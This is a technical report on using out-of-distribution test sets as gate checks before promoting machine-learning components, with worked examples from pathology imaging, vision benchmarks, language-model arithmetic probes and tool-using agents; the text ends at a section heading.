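# Out-of-distribution probes as a stage-entry check for AI components: what they detect and what they miss

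## What the check is and where it sits in development

Out-of-distribution testing means testing a machine-learning model on inputs that differ from its training data in ways the tester has chosen. Developers usually train a model on most of a dataset and judge it by its score on the rest, called the held-out test set. That score estimates how the model will do on more data of the same sort, but not how it will do in another hospital, on another camera or with other users. A team can test for such changes before moving the model to its next stage, such as from research into a product or from staff use to public release. "Stage-entry check" describes this use of the tests but is not a standard term. Engineers more often write about gated reviews, stress tests, shifted evaluation and robustness testing.

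*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) includes a record card for a "neuropathology copilot", a program that classifies microscope images of brain tissue while a medical expert works alongside it. Its accuracy on the five main types of brain cancer is above 97%. The card also lists a key assumption, that the training images and the images in use come from exactly the same sensors, and a caveat that changing the imaging source will require retraining the whole model. If a second hospital with another make of scanner wanted the program, the developers would have good reason to distrust the 97% figure there, but they couldn't tell from the card whether accuracy would fall to 95% or to 60%. A few hundred labelled slides from the second scanner would give them an estimate.

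An AI component is a trained model, with its input and output processing, that serves as one part of a larger system. Here, it is the classifier together with the code that prepares its images and formats its output. A stage gate is a review that the component must pass before it enters the next stage of development or use, and promotion is the decision to let it through. Slides held back from the original scanners form an in-distribution (ID) benchmark because they share a source with the training data. The second hospital's slides are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning their source differs from that of the training data in some stated way. Any two batches of data differ somehow, so the label OOD is of little use until the team has written down what differs, such as the scanner, the stain or the patients.

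A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the inputs a component receives later. A probe is a test set, or a group of matched test inputs, that checks behaviour under one stated shift, and the probe suite is all the probes the team runs at a given gate. (Interpretability researchers use "probe" to mean something else, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.) The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the component should work. If a component was trained on data from one hospital, a second hospital can be inside its operating domain but outside its training distribution, which is the usual reason for running a probe.

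Calling an input OOD requires knowing what the model was trained on, and often nobody on the team knows. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek et al., 2025) surveyed 30 practitioners, 11 of whom had used third-party models through an API. Fourteen of the 30 put poor documentation of a model's training and training data among their top five integration problems. Respondents came from LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists, so the counts are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. A team that doesn't know the training data can still state how a probe differs from the team's own benchmark, but that is a weaker claim than saying the probe differs from the training data.

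### Kinds of distribution shift

Write X for the input (a slide) and Y for the correct answer (a diagnosis). The cases a component meets follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

A shift has occurred when this joint distribution differs between training and use. The usual name for a shift depends on which factor of the distribution changed. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, uses the terms covariate, prior and concept shift.

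In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the new scanner might produce sharper images that a pathologist would still read as before. A component can fail even though the relation between slide and diagnosis has not changed, because training constrains it only where there were training data. Many different functions fit those data about equally well, and their outputs can differ widely on images unlike any in the training set.

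Prior shift, which many authors call label shift, is a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed. For example, tumours look the same but become more or less common. If half of all slides contain a tumour, a detector that catches 90% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy slides has an accuracy of 92.5%, and about 95% of its alarms are correct. In a screening clinic where 2% of slides contain a tumour, the same detector's accuracy rises to 94.9%, but only about 27% of its alarms are correct. A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the detector worked better in the clinic.

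Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). If pathologists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the correct label for the same slide can change, and a component that correctly learned the old criteria will then be wrong. The component needs new labels, or an extra input that records which criteria apply.

New classes are the remaining difficulty. A classifier that must choose among five types of tumour will get every case of a sixth type wrong. The only useful response to such a case is to decline to answer.

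Real shifts usually change more than one of these factors. A hospital that stains its slides more heavily changes P(X), since its images are darker. It may also change P(Y | X), because a shade of purple that indicated densely packed nuclei under the old stain now indicates ordinary tissue. If the hospital is also a referral centre, P(Y) changes as well. A probe is therefore easier to define by its source (a particular scanner, laboratory or period) than by its factor. The team uses the factors afterwards, to decide what sort of repair might work.

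### Answering correctly, recognising the unfamiliar, resisting attack

People use "robustness" to mean at least three different properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Let f be the component, P the distribution of its training data, and Q a shifted distribution.

Accuracy under shift is the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) is drawn from Q. It is an average over cases from the new setting.

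OOD detection is judged by which inputs a detector flags as unlike the training data, not by the answers a model gives. A tester counts how many inputs from Q the detector flags and how many ordinary inputs from P it flags by mistake. Abdelkader and colleagues describe the baseline method, maximum softmax probability, which treats an input as OOD if the classifier's highest class probability falls below a threshold.

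Resistance to deliberate attack is a worst-case property. The tester starts from an ordinary input x and checks whether f(x + δ) = y for every disturbance δ smaller than some limit ε. An attacker can search for a δ that breaks the component, whereas the changes a new scanner introduces aren't chosen to make it fail.

According to the copilot's card, the program correctly flags non-tissue material as anomalous. That result is about detection and doesn't show how accurate the program is on real tissue from another scanner. The program might diagnose those slides well and flag none of them, or it might flag all of them, which would be safe but useless to the second hospital. Developers also can't infer much from the program's resistance to tiny pixel changes about how it would handle a heavier stain, because a stain alters the image far more than any ε testers normally allow.

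Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish robustness from what they call intercepting errors by whether an input falls within the component's "application domain". Robustness covers disturbances inside that domain, where the component should still answer correctly. Inputs well outside it fall under intercepting errors, where the aim is to detect them. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that produces a large error, are classed under robustness because they generally express a weakness in the model that matters even when there is no attacker. That is a fair point about diagnosis, but it leaves average-case and worst-case results under one heading, so a reader of a "robustness" score has to ask which of them it includes. Working engineers seem to distinguish OOD data from adversarial attacks. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 17 of 30 respondents put OOD data among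 their top five production problems, and nine put adversarial attacks there.

### A worked model of gated development

Lavin and colleagues adapted NASA's readiness levels, which track a technology's maturity, for machine learning. Their scale runs from Level 0, where there may be no data yet, to Level 9, where the system is in use. A component leaves each level through a review, and its record card moves with it. The review panel widens from a single research lead at Level 0, to colleagues from applied AI and engineering at Level 3, to representatives of every group with a stake by Level 8. A system with several components has the level of its least mature one. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), a shorter first version, adds that a team with an off-the-shelf recognition model would start at Level 4, but that no technology may skip a level once it has started.

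The data becomes more realistic over the early levels. Researchers may use a synthetic sample at Level 1 and a simulated testbed at Level 2, but they need real, representative data by Level 4. Level 5 is the handover from research to product.

Shifted data come in at Level 6, while engineers are turning the prototype into product code. Lavin and colleagues want additional data at this level, including adversarial examples, inputs altered without changing their meaning (to see whether the component treats them like the originals), and data from different sources (to check how well the trained model generalises). The second hospital's slides are of this last kind. The 2020 version didn't include such data at Level 6, which covered only product code, product requirements and a general call to make the modules robust.

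The 2021 text lists the shifted data as work for Level 6, but it directs the Level 6 review to code quality, product requirements, service agreements, data pipelines, ethics and legal compliance instead. A team could collect the slides, get a bad result and still pass, unless it had already written a minimum accuracy on new sources into its product requirements. Anyone adopting the framework as a stage-entry check would have to add that requirement.

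At Level 7 engineers integrate the component into existing systems, and here the review does look at the test suites. Scenario tests run the component through situations that are critical for its particular use. A risk table helps the team to choose them, and Lavin and Renard give the formula:

risk = p(failure) × value

where the value is a whole number from 1 to 10. By that measure a 5% chance of failure in a part worth 10 (a risk of 0.5) outranks a 20% chance in a part worth 2 (0.4). Metamorphic tests check a relation between the outputs for related inputs. Turn a slide by ninety degrees, for instance, and the diagnosis should not change. The team needs no correct label for such a test, which makes it cheap, but a component that gives the same wrong diagnosis twice will pass. Lavin and colleagues recommend these tests partly against underspecification, the situation in which one training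 procedure can return many models that score equally well on the benchmark and behave differently elsewhere.

Level 8 ends with a decision on whether to deploy. The panel reviews every technical and product requirement and its supporting evidence. This level also includes trials beside or on live traffic (shadow and canary testing), because Lavin and colleagues regard problems with real-world data as "impossible to anticipate and design for". In one of their own projects, a phone application that recognises rubbish for recycling, the developers wrote tests for different distribution shifts at several points in the pipeline, ran shadow tests, and required complete, automated coverage to pass Level 8. They tested at several points because a slight decline in the first vision model barely affects the next step, in which the user supplies some input, so the decline can stay hidden until an uncommon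 image arrives and the whole application fails.

After deployment, any change to a component sends it back to Level 7 or earlier, so a probe result applies only to the version tested. If the developers retrain the copilot on slides from the second hospital, they need to test it again on the first hospital's slides too. A related problem arose with the framework's other industrial example, a detector of defects in metal surfaces. Differences between deployment sites upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, and the team handled this in its automated release pipeline.

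The people who developed the framework supplied all of these examples, and none compares teams that used the levels with teams that did not. The levels are a sensible guide to where a gate can be placed, but the paper does not measure whether such gates reduce failures in use.

### What a checklist can leave out

*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 rubric by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, gives a system a score instead of placing it in a sequence of stages. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a system with totals of 6, 5, 6 and 1 scores 1. A score above 5 counts as exceptional.

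None of the 28 tests is called an OOD test. The closest one checks quality on important slices of the data, such as users in one country. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose overall accuracy improves by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by 50%. They suggest hard limits, for instance an error below 5% on each slice and a rise of less than 1% since the last release. This catches a good deal, but only within data the team already holds, so it can't cover a hospital that has contributed no slides. Another test requires an automated system to approve or reject each new model before it serves real traffic. This is a small stage gate, but the suggested evidence is again a validation set and the previous version's predictions. A component could therefore score very highly on this rubric without being tested on data from an unfamiliar source before it goes live.

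In the interviews behind the rubric, Breck and colleagues talked to 36 teams at Google. One speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because it dealt only with waveforms. When asked whether they had checked its performance on African American Vernacular English, the team members paused for a long time and agreed that they had something to address. A probe for that dialect would have measured the problem, but the team acknowledged it because someone asked about a specific population. The system's existing scores had not prompted them to do so.

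The rubric also covers training/serving skew, which people confuse with distribution shift. Breck and colleagues define it as a mismatch that arises when two pieces of code compute the same feature differently, so the same example gets one value in training and another in use. The cause is a software bug rather than a change in the world. They call the test for skew perhaps the most important and the least implemented in the set. The questionnaire of Abdelkader and colleagues puts "training-serving skew" in brackets after "out-of-distribution data", as if the two were one problem, so some of those 17 respondents may have had software faults in mind. A team that sees a component fail on a new source should rule out skew first, since comparing logged feature values takes less work than collecting labelled slides.

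The Fraunhofer catalogue requires "OOD tests" of the AI component, but uses the term more narrowly than the name suggests. Poretschkin and colleagues define OOD data as input outside the application domain and not part of the original problem. Their OOD test measures the proportion of such cases in which the detection mechanism works. A related extrapolation test goes further. The developers split their data into structurally different parts, retrain the component without one of them, and check whether the detector flags that part when it is reintroduced.

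So if the product is supposed to serve the second hospital, that hospital's slides would not appear in the catalogue's OOD tests but would come under two other requirements. First, where training data do not correspond to the data in operation, the developers must evaluate on related data sets that lie within the application domain but differ qualitatively from the training and test data, for example because they were acquired by a different method. Second, the developers must run robustness tests for the disturbances they have identified as relevant, such as sensor noise. A team that runs only the OOD tests and reports a good detection rate has not examined accuracy under shift.

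The catalogue sets no universal pass mark. Developers choose a metric and a target interval for each disturbance, justify both given the possible harm, and document any shortfall. They test the component first on its own and then inside the working application. Letting developers set their own criteria suits a catalogue that has to cover both medical imaging and factory scheduling, but it makes the check depend mostly on how well they justify their choices.

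### Frontier models and European law

For large general-purpose models, the stages depend more on whom and what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. For staff use, it tests alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and monitors behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. These measures address conduct and containment and do not list input shifts to probe.

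OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) raises the OOD problem under another name, external validity, which is the degree to which a test result carries over to real use. The issue arises with static evaluations (fixed sets of tests), one of its methods alongside monitoring in training and deployment and adversarial auditing. For a model trained on an enormous range of text, this is probably the better way to put the problem, because few people could say with confidence what lies outside the training set, but they can say how a test differs from the work the model will be doing. OpenAI has also argued for something like a stage gate inside training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally that would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk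 of the kind other safety-critical industries use, although OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists this duty among the obligations that the European Commission proposed to delay. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the delay on 16 June, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the changes were in force. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

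Parliament waited so that the necessary standards and support measures could be in place first. Article 15 names a property that a system must have, but developers still need a method for demonstrating it. The European standards, which cover risk management and datasets among other subjects, should supply some of that method. When Danish Standards described their progress, several had been out for public consultation that spring and others were in final approval. For now, a European team has to use its own engineering judgement to decide whether to test its classifier on a second hospital's slides.

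## Choosing and building the probes

A team that decides to test its classifier on a second hospital's slides has chosen one probe. Slides can differ in many other ways, and pathologists don't have time to label examples of them all, so the team has to work out which differences matter most for the classifier.

### From the operating domain to a list of probes

Choosing and building the probes starts with a written description of the component's operating domain. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to describe this domain in detail, give examples, and distinguish it from similar domains they did not build the component for. For the brain-tumour classifier, the description might name three makes of scanner, three strengths of stain and five types of tumour, and exclude slides from children.

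The team then compares that description with the training data. The simplest coverage measure in the Fraunhofer catalogue divides the domain into a grid and checks whether every cell contains data. Here the grid has 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 cells, and an empty cell is a shift the component will meet in normal use. Grids soon become too large, since ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 cells. The catalogue allows a written argument where counting is impossible. A grid also contains only the conditions somebody thought of, so it helps to ask the second hospital's laboratory staff what they do differently.

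The next step is to rank the shifts. Lavin and Renard's formula, probability of failure times value, needs adapting here. The probability of failure is the chance that a shift occurs multiplied by the chance that the component errs under that shift. Nobody knows the second number before running the probe, so the team can only rank shifts by how common they will be and how much harm an error would do. The table shows how this ranking might look for the classifier, with made-up numbers.

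| Difference from the training data | Share of cases | Harm of an error (1–10) | Share × harm | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New make of scanner | 40% | 8 | 3.2 | Correct diagnosis at a stated minimum rate |
| Heavier stain | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | Correct diagnosis at a stated minimum rate |
| Blurred scan | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | Correct diagnosis or a request to rescan |
| Tumour type absent from training | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | No diagnosis, referral to a pathologist |

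Ranking shifts by likelihood times harm puts the unknown tumour type last, although a confident wrong diagnosis there may be the classifier's worst possible error. A sensible correction is to build a probe for every shift above some level of harm, however rare.

The last column has to be complete before anyone runs a test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use "contract" to mean an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could show to be false. For example, "the same diagnosis before and after restaining on at least 95 of 100 slides" is a contract, but "robust to staining" is too vague to be one. Without a contract, a team that gets a bad result can decide afterwards that the failed slides were unfair. The right answer can also change with the shift. If a blur hides the cell nuclei, the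 component should ask for a new scan, because it could only get the diagnosis right by luck.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive probes

D'Amour and colleagues describe three forms of stress test. A stratified test scores separate groups within an existing test set, such as patients of different ages, as the slice test in Google's rubric does. The group scores also let a team estimate what will happen when the mix of cases changes. If acc(a) is the accuracy in group a and Q(a) is that group's share of cases in the new setting, then

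expected accuracy = Σ Q(a) · acc(a)

provided the cases within each group stay the same. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of adults' slides and 80% of children's. With 5% children its accuracy is 97.1%. In a children's hospital where they make up 90% of cases, it would be 81.8%. The calculation works only if somebody has recorded the feature that defines the groups.

In a shifted test, the team scores the component on cases from a different distribution. The team can collect these cases from a new source, as with the second hospital, or transform inputs it already has and keep the labels. The best-known example of the second method is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression faults to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A shifted test gives an average, so if accuracy falls from 97% to 85% at the second hospital, the team can't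 tell from the average whether the scanner, the stain or the patients caused the drop.

Contrastive tests can separate these causes. Like the metamorphic tests that Lavin and colleagues recommend, they compare outputs for matched inputs, which here differ in one respect. For the classifier, a technician could put the same glass slides through both scanners. The tissue, stain and patient would then be identical, so if the diagnosis changed, the scanner would be the likely reason. Scanning some slides twice on the old machine would show how often the diagnosis changes by chance. It makes sense to run the shifted test first to find out whether there is a problem, then use contrastive tests to locate it.

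When real matched sets aren't available, some teams generate their own. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to test whether image classifiers recognise a dog's breed or only the background that usually appears with it. The link between breed and background is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in some conditions of use. They wrote a prompt template with blanks for breed, fur, pose, place and time of day, and used an image generator to turn the completed prompts into pictures. A captioning program then described each picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". The resulting dataset has 152,064 images of four breeds against six backgrounds.

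Because Lynch and colleagues had images of every combination of breed and background, they could set the correlation between the two as they liked. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another stand in a desert, while every test bulldog stands on dirt. In another version, each of two pairs of breeds appears with only its own two backgrounds during training, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test time. The method is cheap and easy to copy, but a caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm its breed. A team using the method for tumours would need a pathologist to check the images.

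### Natural shifts and synthetic corruptions

Almost every probe requires a choice between synthetic data, such as Spawrious, and natural data, such as the second hospital's slides. Natural data are expensive to collect and label, and they usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Software can blur ten thousand labelled images in minutes, at any severity the tester wants, but synthetic changes are less realistic. An even haze added to a photograph, for instance, doesn't hide distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does.

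The evidence is mixed on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural shifts. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, to label each pixel as road, pedestrian and so on. They scored the models on real photographs of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at middle severity. Across models, average performance on the two kinds of data had a correlation of 0.759.

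The correlation between synthetic and real conditions was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night scenes, which were simulated by changing brightness. Synthetic frost tracked real fog better than synthetic fog did, at 0.680, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it represents. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that researchers need not photograph shifted conditions, but the low figure for night scenes does not support that conclusion for a car that will drive at night.

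Two older studies of image classification are less encouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that measures of robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) starts from similar findings and proposes selecting corruptions by how well they predict natural robustness, instead of using a standard list. More recently, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that three training methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, but the ImageNet-C results come from a single training run for two of the three methods, so this is weak evidence.

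Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study correlates. Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw performance, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both real and synthetic data. That raises the correlation even if the models lose very different amounts of performance when conditions change. A correlation across models also describes how they rank, so it can help a team choose between two candidates, but the team can't use it to estimate how many pedestrians the chosen one will miss in fog.

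The ranking of models can change with the severity of a shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows this with generated images in which a shift increases gradually, and the same happens across the contrast levels in ImageNet-C. An average over all severities hides these changes, so the team should probe at the severity it expects in use and report that result separately.

Synthetic corruptions are a reasonable choice early on, when a component changes every week and a quick warning is useful. Before promotion, the shifts at the top of the list are worth testing on real data, even if that means only a few hundred cases.

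### Probes for language models and agents

To probe a language model, the tester has to change the text without changing the task, or change the task in a way that still allows a known correct answer. School arithmetic is a popular choice because software can compute the answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues' GSM-Symbolic turns 100 word problems from an older set, GSM8K, into templates. *LPDS* (2026) explains that a template treats names, numbers and other details as blanks, and includes constraints on what can fill them and a step-by-step solution. For example, the original problem might have Ana buying 3 boxes of 12 pencils and giving away 5, which leaves 31. A new version might have Tom buying 7 boxes of 8 and giving away 9, which leaves 47. One constraint would be that nobody gives away more pencils than they have. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping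 Attacks* (2026) describes a pipeline that changes the numbers automatically.

A recent small model does well on this sort of probe. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems in original and modified form. When it reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified problems, and the change turned a right answer into a wrong one on 1.8% of the problems.

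Older models had much more trouble with irrelevant information. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues reported performance drops of up to 65% after adding an irrelevant clause, and took this as a sign of pattern matching instead of reasoning. The two figures come from different probes and models, so they do not measure progress on a single test.

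It's also hard to know what such a drop means. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most probes of this kind mix the operation under test with other skills, such as subject knowledge, multi-step reasoning and ignoring distractions. A model that fails on the irrelevant clause may be bad at arithmetic, or it may have assumed that a sentence in a school problem is there for a reason. A contrastive set with one change per variant helps tell these explanations apart.

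Rewording needs the same care, because a prompt contains instructions and worked examples as well as the problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 of the models originally tested on GSM-Symbolic, first reproducing the test with the original prompt and then rewording the introduction and example solutions. Strict formatting rules alone can lower some models' scores, so a tester who changes the problem and the format together can mistake a formatting failure for a reasoning failure.

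New problems of the same type and difficulty as existing ones are a clean ID benchmark, but they aren't OOD in any useful sense. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites the work of Zhang, Da and colleagues, who in 2024 tested models on new school problems written to resemble old ones. A lower score on the new problems suggests that the model saw the old ones during training. To make new problems OOD as well, the writers have to change something they can name, such as the subject, the dialect or the number of steps.

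For longer inputs, the tester keeps the question and adds text around it, varying the total length and the position of the necessary facts. Extra text makes an input both longer and more distracting, so neutral filler and plausible but irrelevant material are both worth trying. Length can also vary unintentionally in other probes. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) limits every list to ten tools, always including the correct one, so that length doesn't confuse the comparison.

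That work is about agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. An agent chooses a tool from its name and description, so the tester can change both without changing what the tool does. In one example, the description "Get the currency conversion rate from one currency to another at a specified date" is reworded to refer to a "foreign exchange mid-market reference" between two currency codes for a "valuation date". Other variants rename the tool's arguments or add a distractor, such as a tool that forecasts exchange rates. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) applies similar changes to a set of 40 tools with fixed outputs and records which original tool each new name belongs to, so software can score the agent's choices exactly.

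The size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. *AgentPerturb* (2026) analyzed 67 tool changes for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, and found that replacing a description lowered success the most. Adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about five points. A team that tested only dramatic changes, such as missing tools, would have missed the worst problem for this model. The contract also has to state whether an agent that loses a tool should find another way to do the task or report that it can't finish. For example, *AgentPerturb* removes a tool for reading text files, and in some products the developers wouldn't want the agent to work around that.

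If developers have already trained an agent on altered interfaces, a probe built from the same alterations is no longer OOD. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) deals with this by training on some kinds of change and testing on others, including near-identical twin tools, typing errors and distractors. Conditions other than the tool list can also shift. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews tests with silent tool errors, ambiguous instructions and external failures, and adds one with noisy observations and changing environment rules.

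### Whether a probe is out-of-distribution at all

A dataset's reputation as an OOD test usually dates from a particular generation of models. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain drawings, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects in ImageNet, which were unfamiliar to models trained only on ImageNet's photographs. The web is full of drawings, so CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, had probably seen similar images. It did so well on these sets that many researchers concluded it could generalise to unseen styles. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that LAION-400M, a public web collection of the sort used to train such models, contains closer matches for the sketches and renditions than ImageNet does.

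Removing the training images closest to the test images and retraining CLIP made little difference. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that this test was too weak to vindicate CLIP, because it removed copies and near-copies of test images (sample contamination) but left other images in the same style (domain contamination). At least 6.4% of the images in the pruned collection were still renditions.

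To remove the whole style, they labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and extracted 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained one CLIP model on these and another on a random 57 million images from the same web collection. On test sets from which they had removed misplaced images, the results were:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
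|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The photographs-only model lost no accuracy on photographs but more than half its accuracy on renditions. The gap stayed about the same when the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not have closed it. Most of the apparent generalisation to new styles came from training on images in those styles.

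If a product has to recognise sketches and the component does so, its pass at the stage gate is valid whether it learned from sketches or generalised to them. But it is a mistake to treat that pass as evidence that the component will cope with a style that was not in its training data.

One response is to build images that the web is unlikely to contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C's blur and compression faults are no longer OOD for web-trained models, and they introduce six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third changes the brightness of alternate squares. They used three checks to compare the new images with LAION. They searched LAION and easily found images that looked like ImageNet-C's corruptions. They tested models on both benchmarks, and the models did much worse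 on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and spread of two image sets' features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Difficulty is the weakest of these checks, since an image can be hard simply because the distortion has destroyed the object. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large model directly on distorted images to see how much information remained. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the images were solvable. Any team that invents a corruption should run a similar check, or at least ask a few people to attempt the task. The drawback of LAION-C's novel distortions is that no camera produces such pictures. Usually, the more certain a tester is that the component has never seen a distortion, the less likely the component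 is to meet it in use.

Leaving out a category is another common way to make an OOD test, and it can fail even when the training data are fully known. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, created more than 700 such tests from three materials databases. In some, they removed every compound containing a given element, trained models on the rest, and used them to predict the missing compounds' formation energy. One neural network, ALIGNN, achieved an R² above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) on 85% of the single-element tests. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so on 68%. Tests that left out crystal symmetries were easier still, partly because a slight distortion can move a crystal into another symmetry class while leaving its structure almost unchanged.

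The explanation is that ALIGNN receives an element's attributes, such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so magnesium falls among elements the model has already seen. Li and colleagues call a test set statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set, and representationally OOD if the test cases lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. To tell the two apart, they projected the representations onto a plane and estimated the density of training data around each test case.

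When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the test cases lay in well-covered regions, but when oxygen was left out, 87% lay outside them, and R² for those cases was close to zero. The method also showed that models trained on simpler materials were interpolating when they made accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements, since 92% of those materials lay within the training region. Other researchers had presented this well-known result as an emergent ability of large models.

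A team can copy this density check if it has the training data and can read the model's internal representation. Errors are more common in sparse regions, but density doesn't predict each error. Because density depends on the representation, the same probe may be OOD for one component and in-distribution for another, even if both had the same training data.

### Selecting hard cases and grading them

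For a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, developers often have neither the training data nor a fixed list of categories to leave out. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, look instead for familiar objects in unfamiliar circumstances: a handbag at the edge of a kitchen scene, or an object with an unusual shape. They start with photographs from public sets of everyday and driving scenes, in which people have already labelled the objects. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then score how well each label matches its image. Write S(x, c) for the score of image x with the true label c. A model flags the pair if either

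S(x, c) < T or S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) < 0

where T is a fixed threshold and c′ ranges over the other candidate labels. In words, the match is weak, or some other label matches better. Pairs that one model flags go into a simpler set, OOD-S, and pairs that both flag go into a hard set, OOD-H. People check a sample. The final benchmark has about 22,000 simpler and 18,000 hard cases, each with two questions (whether the image contains the object, and whether it does not), so that a model can't score well by always answering yes. Most of the ten models tested lost 20 to 30% of their accuracy on the hard set compared with ordinary cases.

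It is debatable whether these cases are OOD. Lin and colleagues estimate that the overlap with training data is negligible for 49 of 50 open models. For closed models, their evidence is a similar drop in accuracy. But the cases were selected because two models did poorly on them, so it isn't surprising that other models do poorly too, especially since many vision-language models use image encoders trained in much the same way as CLIP. OODBench is better understood as a collection of hard cases, and its method is useful for finding them. A team with a large store of labelled images could use two outside models to pick the few thousand most worth including in a probe.

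Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid the question of training data altogether and grade a shift by how much trouble it gives people. They used existing records of people sorting distorted images into 16 categories, with 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The score for each combination is

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / s

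where the logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and s is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted images. Suppose people get 95% right on clear images and 80% on blurred ones, and s is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 1.39, so Δ is about −3.1. A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance.

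The scale makes different distortions comparable, which their raw settings are not, since no amount of blur is obviously equal to a given loss of contrast. It also gives a reason to drop the extreme cases, where little or nothing recognisable remains. And it matters for choosing models. Xu and colleagues compared models' mistakes with people's and found that the ranking of two common designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers, reverses between the near and far groups. (Their abstract and introduction disagree about which design leads in which group.)

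How difficult people find a distortion is still only a rough guide to how well a model will handle it. In the LAION-C experiments, Li and colleagues found that the best model far outperformed the best human observer on stickers and geometric shapes, while people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that cuts the picture into bent vertical lines. The data that Xu and colleagues used also had only four people for each combination. For tumour slides, the observers would have to be pathologists, and a team that can get several of them to read the same distorted slides might do better to have them label real slides from the second hospital.

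## Scoring the probes: measures, sample sizes and thresholds

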